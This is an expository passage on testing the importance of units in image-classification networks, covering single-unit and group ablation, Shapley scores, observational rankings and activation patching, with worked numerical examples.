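Measuring selectivity or correlation requires running images through the network. A unit's weights can be read without running any, and some measures of them predict fairly well how much damage removing the unit does. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the L1 norm of the weights was the only score associated with greater overall damage, and it was also associated with a larger drop on the most affected class.

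Meyes and colleagues looked at how a unit's weights had changed during training. Their digit classifier is small enough to examine unit by unit, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classifies 94.6% of the test digits correctly. They removed each of the 20 first-layer units in turn.

| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Where the damage fell |
|---|---|---|
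| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly the digits 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly the digit 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little damage |

Removing the most important unit impaired the classification of several digits. Unit 19 mainly affected one digit, which would make it easier to explain to a person, but removing it did only about a quarter as much overall damage. Meyes and colleagues note that this agrees with the earlier finding on selectivity. They did not calculate their units' selectivity, so the comparison is based on which digits were classified less accurately after each removal.

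These drops are far larger than those in AlexNet. With only 20 units, few others can take over when one is removed, so the drops are a poor guide to the size of the effects in a layer with hundreds of channels.

Meyes and colleagues compared each unit's 784 incoming weights before and after training, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than the other. In general, the more a unit's weights had changed, the more damage removing it did. The pattern also held across 400 units in 20 further networks. The test is an imperfect measure of change because it would largely miss weights that spread out equally in both directions during training.

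Four of the 20 units (6, 11, 13 and 18) had barely changed from their random starting weights, and removing any one of them did little harm. These units could still rank high by correlation with the output. A randomly weighted sum of pixels will usually differ between a 1 and an 8 because the two digits cover different parts of the picture, so the activation of such a unit could correlate with the network's probability for one of those digits even if later layers hardly used it.

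The size of a single connection's weight is not a reliable sign of its importance either. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet by size, and again by how much accuracy the network lost when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings had at most about 25% of their weights in common, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

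Despite the title, Chen and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one weight, and they say that removing a weight differs from removing a unit. The low overlap they found may also reflect a noisy measurement. Deleting one connection from a large network will often change only a few predictions or none, so many weights must be nearly tied in the accuracy ranking. A channel's L1 norm adds up the sizes of hundreds or thousands of weights and could be a useful score even if the size of each one is a poor guide.

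### The images on which a unit matters

People usually name a unit after the few images that activate it most. Zhou and colleagues, for example, show the nine images that most activate their bed unit. But the unit's effect on the network may come largely from other images.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the effect on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Their measure of effect gives equal weight to the change in the image's loss, as a share of the network's total loss, and the change in whether the network labels the image correctly, as a share of all correct labels. For each channel, they then sorted the images by the channel's mean activation and added up the absolute effects, starting with the highest activations.

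| Images with the highest activation | Share of a channel's total effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 100 images has about 7.6 times the average effect, and about ten times in the last group of layers. But there are so few of them that they account for only 1.5% of the total effect. The half of the images with the lowest activations accounts for over 22%.

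Some of this follows from the arithmetic of setting a unit to zero. If the output is a weighted sum, zeroing a unit with weight w and activation h changes the output by wh, so the top tenth of images accounts for the same share of the total effect as of the total activation. If a channel responds moderately to almost every image, the effect of zeroing it will be spread over almost every image. Replacing the channel's activation with its mean would give a different distribution, because images with unusually low activations would also change a lot.

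The measure also depends on how close each image is to changing labels, so even a weak activation can matter when two classes are nearly tied.

One channel in ResNet-50's last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow detector and might test it only on winter scenes. They would then miss its influence on decisions about dogs.

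Zhou and colleagues' result for the bed unit is compatible with this. Bedrooms and youth hostels can show the largest drops because they contain beds, even if small effects on hundreds of other classes add up to more. Finding everything a unit does therefore requires testing it on the whole range of images, including those that activate it weakly.

Even a highly active unit can push the output down, as Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the winning logit. In the early layers, channels that strongly raised the logit at some positions in an image also tended to strongly lower it at others. Most correlation rankings average a channel's activation over all positions, which gives a single positive value and hides these opposing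 effects.

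## What removing groups of units and retraining add

Removing a single unit often changes little because other units supply the same evidence. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5, and units h₁ and h₂ both equal 1 on a cat picture. Setting either unit to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the label is still "cat". Setting both to zero reduces the sum to 0, and the label changes. Removing one unit at a time would therefore show no effect on the label, even though the two units together determine it.

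Because of this redundancy, a null result for one unit does not prove that the unit plays no part in the decision. In this example, the experimenter could find the effect by measuring the sum instead of the label, since each removal lowers the sum by 1. If the network used the larger of the two activations instead, removing one unit would leave the score at 1, so measuring the score would not reveal the effect.

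Testing many pictures also helps, because units are seldom redundant on every picture. If a cat is half hidden, both units might output 0.3. Their sum of 0.6 is just enough for "cat", so removing either unit changes the label.

A third unit, h₃, could have the same activation as the other two on every picture but a weight of zero. All three would correlate equally with the output, and on a clear cat picture, removing any one of them would not change the label. Removing h₁ and h₂ together would flip the label, but removing h₁ and h₃ together would not. One way to find the unit that has no effect is to remove all three and restore them one at a time. Restoring h₁ or h₂ alone brings back the label "cat", but restoring h₃ alone does not.

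In a real layer, nobody knows beforehand which units can compensate for each other's removal. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and about 10¹⁵⁴ possible groups, so researchers need a rule for choosing which groups to remove.

### Removing the units with the largest individual effects

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on a given class. They then set the top-ranked channels to zero together, without retraining the network. They used training photographs for the ranking and held-out photographs to measure the effect of removing groups, so chance patterns in the held-out photographs could not influence the ranking.

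For ski resorts, the four most important channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered ski-resort accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups gave these results:

| Channels removed | Ski-resort accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
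| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the drop from 81.4% to 53.5% means that it goes from recognizing about 63 of every 100 ski resorts to about 7. The validation set has 100 photographs per class, so removing the 20 channels would make the network miss about 56 more ski resorts. But overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or about 250 photographs, so the same channels must also help it recognize other scenes.

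The pattern held across classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for each class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Single-unit tests therefore found the right group in this network, and redundancy had not hidden the main units for a class. The remaining 492 channels could not replace the top 20, though they may include weak backups, and some are essential for other classes.

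Bau and colleagues also report that the important units mostly correlate positively with their class. This gives some support to a correlation ranking, but someone using the ranking needs the converse, that positively correlated units are mostly important. Suppose 200 of the 512 channels correlate positively with ski resorts, including 19 of the 20 important ones. A positively correlated channel picked at random would then have less than a 10% chance of being important.

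They came closer to testing the converse in a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked its units by a purely observational score, how well the areas where each unit was active matched the areas where trees appeared. Removing the top 20 units reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact, so the ranking had found a group that affected the output. Other units must have produced the remaining trees.

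A similar network that generates pictures of kitchens also shows signs of redundancy. One of its units predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window, but the network often produces large windows while that unit is inactive.

### Averaging over many groups

Restoring units one at a time can also miss a unit's contribution. Suppose three working units each equal 1 on an image of a cat, and the network labels the image a cat when their sum is above 1.5. Removing one unit leaves a sum of 2, so the label doesn't change, and restoring one unit after removing all three gives a sum of only 1, so the label doesn't return. Both tests show no effect for any unit, although any two units are sufficient for the label. The experimenter therefore also has to test groups of intermediate size.

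Ghorbani and Zou do this with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among its members. For a network with a set N of n units, unit i gets the score

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

S ranges over every group of units that excludes i, and |S| is the number of units in the group. V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that exclude i. The score is the average improvement from switching unit i on, with each group size weighted equally. Equivalently, one can switch the units on in random order, record how much performance improves when unit i comes on, and average over many orders.

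In the example with h₁ and h₂, V is 1 if the network recognizes the cat and 0 if it does not. Switching on h₁ raises V by 1 when h₂ is off and by 0 when h₂ is on. The score for h₁ is the average of these two values, ½, and h₂ also scores ½. The idle unit h₃ scores 0 because adding it to a group never raises V. Single-unit ablation tests each unit only with all the others on, so it gives all three units 0.

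The Shapley value does not show why a unit matters. If the network needed both h₁ and h₂ to recognize a cat, each would again score ½, although removing either would now change the label. Units in large redundant groups can also rank low. Ten interchangeable units jointly worth 1 score 0.1 each, below a single unit worth 0.2.

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final layer, too many for an exact calculation. Ghorbani and Zou remove filters in random orders, stop measuring each order once the network no longer works, and concentrate on filters that might belong in the top 100. Stopping early cuts the computation by almost nine-tenths. The method has trouble detecting the value of a filter with 50 good backups, because removing that filter would have an effect only after all 50 were gone, and by then random removal would usually have broken the rest of the network.

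Removing the top ten filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Many of the top 100 filters are in early layers, and the whole network depends on what those layers compute. The drop in overall accuracy therefore doesn't mean that these filters explain why the network gives two photographs different labels.

For particular classes, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then calculated Shapley scores for the rest based on how often the network recognized the class. In the results they show, for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters for a class sharply reduced recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking was generally better at finding groups of filters whose removal did damage than rankings by single-unit removal,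 weight size or response size, which suggests that single-unit removal misses some important filters. They did not include activation–output correlation in this comparison.

One of the critical dumbbell filters responds to people with visible arms. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that it does so because arms and dumbbells often appear together in photographs. The filter affects the network's ability to recognize dumbbells, even though an arm is not part of one. A correlation between objects in the training photographs can thus become a causal connection inside the network.

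Ghorbani and Zou also trained two copies of SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender, one of them with dropout. The dropout copy withstood the removal of its highest-scoring filters better, and its filters' scores were closer to zero. Removing its top 30 filters could still destroy its performance.

### Removing units in order of an observational score

A more direct test of an observational ranking is to remove units in ranked order and see whether performance falls faster than when they are removed in random order. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, with fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10. They removed neurons cumulatively because redundancy often makes the effect of removing just one negligible. They averaged results over 50 networks per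 setting, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

For most of their analysis, they reduced each neuron's activation to two values, roughly "active" and "silent". They then calculated its mutual information with the class and two other scores. Entropy measures how evenly the neuron divides its time between the two values. Kullback–Leibler selectivity is

max_y Σ_t p(t | y) log₂[ p(t | y) / p(t) ]

where t is the neuron's value and y is a class. It is large if the neuron behaves very differently on at least one class. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active on exactly one class scores 3.3 bits, and one that is active on exactly five scores 1 bit. Mutual information puts these two neurons in the opposite order.

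Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together by mutual information. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was slight in networks trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, but large in those trained with dropout.

The damage came from mixing layers. First-layer neurons had less mutual information than second-layer neurons, so removing neurons in order, lowest first, eliminated almost all of the first layer before any of the second and left the second layer with almost no input. Within single layers, the relationship was generally reversed, an example of Simpson's paradox: removing neurons with high mutual information did more damage than removing random ones, and removing neurons with low mutual information did less.

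The within-layer result varied with the network's design and training:

- With ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero, the relationship was clear in networks trained with L2 regularization or dropout. It was weak with batch normalization, and also with sigmoid neurons, which squeeze every total into the range from 0 to 1.
- In the second layer of the MNIST networks, the order of removal made little difference. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the neurons there carried a lot of information about the class.
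- Wide layers contained many inactive neurons, which strengthened the relationship because even a crude score can separate active neurons from inactive ones. In the 250-neuron third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 70 neurons were active. Removing those 70 stopped the network from classifying at all, and removing the other 180 had a negligible effect.

The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which has 500 neurons, was highly redundant. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons to stop the layer from working, although 100 of those were enough for full performance. Testing neurons one at a time in such a layer could easily show no effect, even for neurons that together are enough for full performance.

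Amjad and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which neurons are informative only jointly. Suppose the class is 1 when exactly one of two neurons is active and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Each neuron has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the class. But if the network computes the class from both, setting either neuron to zero makes it wrong half the time. Single-unit ablation therefore detects that the network depends on each neuron, which every observational score computed on one neuron at a time would miss.

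Cumulative ablation has a weakness as a test of individual units. Duplicates get similar scores, so the experimenter removes them at about the same time. This reveals the joint effect of redundant units, but an idle unit such as h₃ is removed along with h₁ and h₂ and seems to contribute to the damage.

These networks were not convolutional, and Amjad and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to networks that are. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* provides some evidence by removing channels from one module (a group of consecutive layers) of ResNet-50 at a time. In the early and intermediate modules, removing the most class-selective channels first did less damage than removing channels in random order, but in the last module it did more. The pattern held over ten trained networks and suggests that a selectivity ranking is much more useful near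 the output.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested groups of units by observation and by removal. They sorted the units in each layer into 16 groups of equal size, according to how active each unit was on average and how much more active it was on a target class than on others. For each group, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from the group's activations. They also set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of labels. They used 50 ImageNet classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101.

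The probes worked best on groups that were either much more or much less active on the target class. Removing the less active groups did not affect the network's ability to identify that class. Removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage. In AlexNet, removing this group from the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places in the ranking, while removing any one group lowered "junco", a kind of bird, by no more than 60. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, other groups mattered too.

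Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes find many units the network barely relies on. Part of this result comes from how they measured reliance. They averaged the damage over images of the target class, and setting a unit to zero hardly changes it if it is already nearly inactive on those images. Such a unit might still keep the network from giving that label to other images. Mean ablation would be a useful check, since zeroing changes highly active units most.

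The finding shows why ranking units by the absolute value of their correlation can be misleading. A unit whose activation is low whenever the network outputs "bookcase" can rank near the top, but silencing it on a picture of a bookcase will do almost nothing because its activation is already low. Any effect it has would appear when the experimenter raised its activation.

### Changing what the network learns

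All these experiments remove units from a finished network. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead, partly because redundancy makes single-unit ablation hard to interpret. They added average class selectivity to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (average selectivity)

The training loss combines the usual cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, with a selectivity term weighted by α. A negative α penalizes selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 is ordinary training. Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. The experiment used 20 networks for each setting of α.

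| Network and data | Change in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

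Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. With α = 5, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

Penalizing selectivity in single units could shift it into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The penalty generally lowered this maximum too, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same, so class information was still available near the output, though less of it was in single units.

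The timing of the penalty also matters. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* describes ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with a strong penalty on class selectivity (α = −20) in the early and intermediate modules. Applying the penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout the 90 epochs of training. Networks with a penalty that began after one to five epochs did about as well as those with no penalty. Networks penalized only for the first few epochs took more than 20 epochs to recover. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs did not improve learning.

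The harm from an early penalty suggests that selective units help the network learn, even if it can later do without them. The researchers propose that these units provide crude shortcuts while the network is still nearly linear, but the mechanism is unknown.

Changing the training shows whether a network needs selective units to learn its task, while ablation shows whether a trained network uses the ones it has. For example, two networks could sort equal numbers of cats, dogs and birds in different ways. The first has a unit that is active only on cats, with a selectivity of 1, and uses it to recognize them. The second has one unit that is active on cats and dogs and another that is active on cats and birds, each with a selectivity of 0.33, and it reports a cat when both are active. Both networks recognize every cat, so the task doesn't require selective units, but the first network would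 stop recognizing cats if its cat unit were set to zero.

The training results count against assuming that a selective unit must be important, but they do not directly test a unit's correlation with the network's output.

### What a null result is worth

If removing one unit changes a decision, and the change is not an artefact of the replacement value, then the unit affects that decision, even if many others do too. The size of the change may understate the unit's role, because the remaining units can compensate for its loss. The class-specific drops that Zhou and colleagues measured after removing single units are what remained after any such compensation. If removing a unit has no effect, we can conclude only that the other units were enough on the images tested.

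However, redundancy should not excuse every failed prediction. Anyone who claims that other units back up a highly correlated unit should be able to find them. One practical test is to remove the unit along with the channels in its layer that correlate most closely with it. This should do more damage than removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. If it doesn't, there is no evidence that this group matters.

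If the group does matter, the experimenter can switch on random halves of its remaining channels and measure the outcome with and without the unit being tested. This small version of the Shapley calculation can distinguish a duplicate that contributes to the outcome from one that doesn't. Ten random halves require 20 runs per unit and photograph. For a layer of 512 channels and 1,000 photographs, that is about 10 million runs, which take less than an hour and a half at 2,000 images per second.

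## How to test a unit by activation patching

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two pictures that differ in one feature, copies a single unit's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves toward its value in the first run. This is a narrower change than removing the unit, which takes away everything it contributes to the network's response to a picture, a loss that other units may make up for.

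Other names for activation patching include interchange intervention and causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers also count ablations as patching. Here, patching means copying a unit's activation from a second picture chosen for how it differs from the first, whereas the resample ablation described earlier uses a random picture.

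### Copying one channel between two pictures

Suppose a channel that responds to snow ranks near the top by its correlation with the "ski resort" logit. To test it, the experimenter takes a photograph of a ski resort (the clean picture) and makes a copy in which grass replaces the snow (the altered picture). The network labels the altered picture "mountain path". The experimenter then has to

1. run the clean picture through the network and save every channel's activations;
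2. run the altered picture;
3. run the altered picture again, overwriting one channel with its saved grid from the clean run, and let the later layers recompute;
4. record the gap in all three runs, which is the "ski resort" logit minus the "mountain path" logit;
5. calculate how much of the difference between the clean and altered gaps the copied channel recovers;
6. repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other channels, and the whole procedure for other pairs of pictures.

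The recovered share is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

The recovered share is 0 if copying the channel changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean picture's full gap. A negative share means the copy pushed the output further from the clean value, and a share above 1 means it overshot that value. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula on models that answer questions about pictures. It also reports how often a patch changes the model's top answer, since a patch can recover a large share without changing the label.

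The share is unreliable when the two pictures have nearly the same gap. If replacing the snow moves the gap by only 0.1, a patch that moves it by 0.3 gets a share of 3. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, therefore keep only pairs in which removing the feature lowers the logit by at least a set amount. Another solution is to average the numerator and denominator separately over all pairs before dividing.

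Testing 512 channels on 1,000 pairs takes 512,000 patched runs, or a little over four minutes at 2,000 images per second. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute.

### A driver and a bystander

The numbers in this example are invented. The four channels are in the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each channel over its positions. The gap is therefore a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant, here −5.3. The gap is 2.8 on the clean picture and −1.2 on the altered one.

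| Channel | Responds to | Clean | Altered | Weight | Gap after copying | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Snowy slopes | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| B | Any snow | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| C | Ski lifts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0 |
| D | White texture | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.25 |

B is correlated with the decision but does not cause it. Its activation changes more between the two pictures than any other channel's, and over many photographs it would correlate strongly with the "ski resort" logit, because snow activates both A and B. But copying B's activation from the clean picture leaves the gap at −1.2, while copying A's raises it to 1.8 and restores the label.

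When the output is a weighted sum, copying a unit with weight w changes it by

w × (clean activation − altered activation)

A bystander has a large difference in activation but a weight of zero. In an earlier layer, the effect isn't simply the difference multiplied by a weight, but the test works the same way. Copying a channel's activation doesn't change the output if no later layer uses that channel.

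Copying C also recovers nothing, but for a different reason. Both pictures show the same ski lift, so C's activation is 2.0 in both and copying it changes nothing. Yet setting C to zero on the clean picture would lower the gap from 2.8 to −0.2 and change the label. The experimenter therefore has to check that a channel's activation differed between the two pictures before concluding that the channel doesn't affect the decision.

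### The pair decides the question

An experimenter can use a pair of pictures, one with snow and one with grass, to test which channels carry the effect of snow on the network's output. To test whether C matters, the experimenter needs a pair in which only one picture has a ski lift.

Pairs that differ in many ways give results that are harder to interpret. Cirillo and colleagues tested a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches) that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They copied the activation of one block's feed-forward module, a small fully connected network, from a run on a vacuum cleaner sound into a run on a rain sound. In the first block, this raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the label. Doing the same in the second or third block also changed the label. These modules carry something that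 distinguishes the two sounds, but the sounds differ in many properties, and the experiment can't show which one mattered.

The same problem can arise in an edited photograph if replacing the snow also removes the skiers. A channel that responds to skiers will then recover part of the gap, and someone who thinks only the snow changed will call it a snow channel. The patch correctly shows that the channel affects the decision, but not which feature it responds to. With four pictures (snow or grass, with or without skiers), the experimenter can patch between two that differ only in snow and then between two that differ only in skiers. This also helps with a channel that responds to both.

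Editing can introduce unintended differences between the pictures. For example, software that fills in the grass may leave it blurrier than the rest of the photograph, which would change the activation of a channel that responds to blur. Wang and Lu exclude pairs with conspicuous editing artefacts or substantial changes to other content. Another control is to edit a patch of sky of the same size with the same software. Channels that recover just as much of the gap on this pair are probably responding to the editing.

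### Matching positions

A channel is a grid of activations, so copying it also copies their positions. The grids of two pictures line up if one picture is an edited copy of the other, but usually not if they are separate photographs. For example, if the bed is on the left in one bedroom and on the right in another, copying a bed channel from the first to the second puts a strong activation where the second bedroom may have a window.

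This misplacement doesn't matter if the network immediately averages the channel over its positions, as ResNet-18 does after its last convolutional layer. It matters in VGG-16, because the fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position. It also matters in earlier layers of either network, because the next filter combines the misplaced bed activation with other channels' activations for the window.

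The experimenter can also copy activations only at the positions where the feature appears. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. It takes the middle-layer activation for one object in a two-object picture and copies it into the corresponding position while the network processes a one-object picture. The network's count changes from 1 to 2.

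Wang and Lu tested local copying in every layer of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their pictures came mainly from Waterbirds, where the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird, and UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. For each picture, they made a version without one of these cues. They then copied activations from this version into the run on the original, using all channels but only the positions the cue had occupied.

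In the earlier layers, this reproduced much of the effect of removing the cue from the picture itself. In later layers it stopped working, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. In ResNet-50, lock-in occurred for 90.8% of the Waterbirds pairs, at a median depth of 61% of the network, and for 86.2% of the UrbanCars pairs, at a median depth of 66%.

By the late layers, the cue's influence had spread to other positions, as we would expect in any deep convolutional network. A single position in VGG-16's last convolutional layer depends on a square of up to 196 × 196 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Replacing snow in one corner can therefore change a late channel over most of its grid. Copying only the positions that contained snow might recover little of the gap even if the channel drives the decision, so in late layers it is safer to copy the whole channel.

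Because Wang and Lu copied all the channels together, their results don't show which channels carried the background's influence.

### Copying in both directions

The experimenter can also copy a channel from the altered run into the clean run and measure the share of the output gap that is lost. If the output is a weighted sum of the channels, this share equals the share recovered by copying the channel from the clean run into the altered run. Otherwise the two shares can be very different, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates with AND and OR gates.

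Suppose that units A and B are both 1 on the clean picture and 0 on the altered one. A later unit combines them.

| How the later unit combines A and B | Clean A copied into altered run | Altered A copied into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: active only if both are active | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| OR: active if either is active | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |

Convolutional networks can contain both AND and OR gates. If A and B are each either 0 or 1, a filter that computes max(0, A + B − 1) is an AND gate, and a layer that passes on the larger of the two activations is an OR gate. Patching in only one direction would give A a score of zero for one of the gates, even though both gates use A.

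### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Lietzow and colleagues describe patching as a test of sufficiency (whether a component can restore a behaviour) and ablation as a test of necessity (whether removing the component removes the behaviour). A patch shows sufficiency only in a particular setting, which *PatchLens* (2026) calls the target context. In the ski resort example, copying A restores the label partly because the ski lift still adds 3.0 to the gap, so the same activation might not be enough in a picture with no lift.

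Copying A's activation from the altered run into the clean run tests whether the part of that activation that depends on snow is necessary for the decision. Zero ablation tests whether A's activation is necessary at all.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out the difference between patching and ablation in an idealized network. Its internal state is a fixed part plus contributions from several components, which Khemais calls carriers:

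F(x) = F₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here αᵢ(x) is the activation of carrier i on input x, and vᵢ is the fixed direction in which the carrier changes the state. F₀ is fixed in that deleting carriers doesn't affect it, but it can depend on the input. A linear function maps the state to a score s, and the network outputs one answer if s is positive and the other if s is negative. βᵢ is the amount that one unit of carrier i's activation adds to s.

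Take a donor input x_A with a positive score and a receiver input x_B with a negative score g. The theorem gives the change in the receiver's score for each intervention:

- Patching carrier i from the donor changes it by βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)].
- Ablating carrier i changes it by −βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

The decision flips if the change in score is greater than −g, the distance from the receiver's score to zero. The change from patching depends on the difference between the carrier's two activations, while the change from ablation depends only on its activation on the receiver, so the size of one doesn't limit the size of the other.

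Khemais then constructs a case in which patching any one carrier flips the decision but ablating any one does not. There are at least two carriers, each with β = 1 and an activation of 1 on the donor and −½ on the receiver, and the receiver's score is −1. Patching one carrier raises the score by 1.5 to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5.

The same thing can happen without negative activations, which channels in most convolutional classifiers can't have. Suppose three channels each have a weight of 1 and an activation of 2 on the clean picture and 0 on the altered one, and the score is the sum of their weighted activations minus 1. The clean picture scores 5 and the altered one −1. Copying any one channel's clean activation into the altered run raises the score to 1 and flips the decision. Setting one channel to zero lowers the clean score only to 3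 and leaves the altered score unchanged, so neither decision flips. The channels are redundant, like the two cat units in the previous section, because any one of them is enough to make the score positive, so no particular one is needed.

The theorem assumes that contributions add up, that deleting one leaves everything else unchanged, and that the readout is linear. As with the covariance formula, these assumptions hold exactly for a logit and the layer just before it, but only approximately for earlier layers. Khemais analyses a similar problem in transformers, where removing one component changes the input to the next. In 39 ablations of small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the idealized model generally predicted the network's behaviour worse when this effect was larger (Spearman correlation −0.83). The experiments did not include convolutional networks.

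Khemais also attributes patches that overshoot the donor's output to this kind of redundancy, but the constructed case doesn't support that. With n carriers, the donor and receiver scores differ by 1.5n, and a single patch recovers 1.5, or 1/n of the difference. In the additive model, one patch can overshoot only if something else in the network changes the score in the opposite direction.

A channel with a large patching effect but a small ablation effect is probably redundant. Removing it together with its likely backups should confirm this. A channel with a large ablation effect but no patching effect may respond to something in both pictures, like the ski lift. It may also be part of an AND gate, which could be checked by copying activations in the other direction.

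### Internal states that no photograph produces

Bleher objected that zero ablation puts the network into a state no image could have produced. Patching uses an activation that the channel had on some image, but combining it with the other channels' activations may still produce a state that no image could.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the activations of two units, plotted against each other for every picture of a class, fill a disc of radius r. One picture lies at the right edge of the disc, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). Copying the first unit's activation from the first picture into the second gives the point (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 × r from the centre. They extend the proof to most other shapes,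 but not to a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one unit can occur with any value of the others.

Copying one unit's activation from another picture can create a combination of activations that rarely occurs on natural pictures. This matters especially for a correlation ranking, because units that correlate strongly with the output often correlate with each other too. Suppose two units have normally distributed activations with the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. On natural pictures, their activations differ by more than 1.34 about 0.3% of the time. If the experimenter copies one unit's activation from another random picture, they differ by that much about 34% of the time.

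Patching can make a unit look causal when it isn't, by creating a combination of activations that never occurs on natural pictures. Suppose that units A and B are both 1 on every picture with snow and 0 on every other picture, and that a later unit computes max(0, A − B) and adds three times the result to the "ski resort" logit. On natural pictures the later unit always outputs 0, so A and B have no influence through it. But copying A alone from a snowy picture into a snowless one makes A − B equal to 1 and raises the logit by 3. Copying A and B together leaves the logit unchanged, which shows that the increase came from the unnatural combination.

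Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. In their example, an experimenter adds the average difference between two classes to the activations for an input from one class, which flips the decision. For one of the two inputs tested, the whole effect comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version, the same change produces the intended decision in some contexts but makes the network choose a third class in others.

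An unnatural state can also be harmless. If later layers ignore the unnatural part, that part doesn't affect the output. An unnatural state also matters less when the claim is only that a channel can change the output than when the claim is about how the network normally decides.

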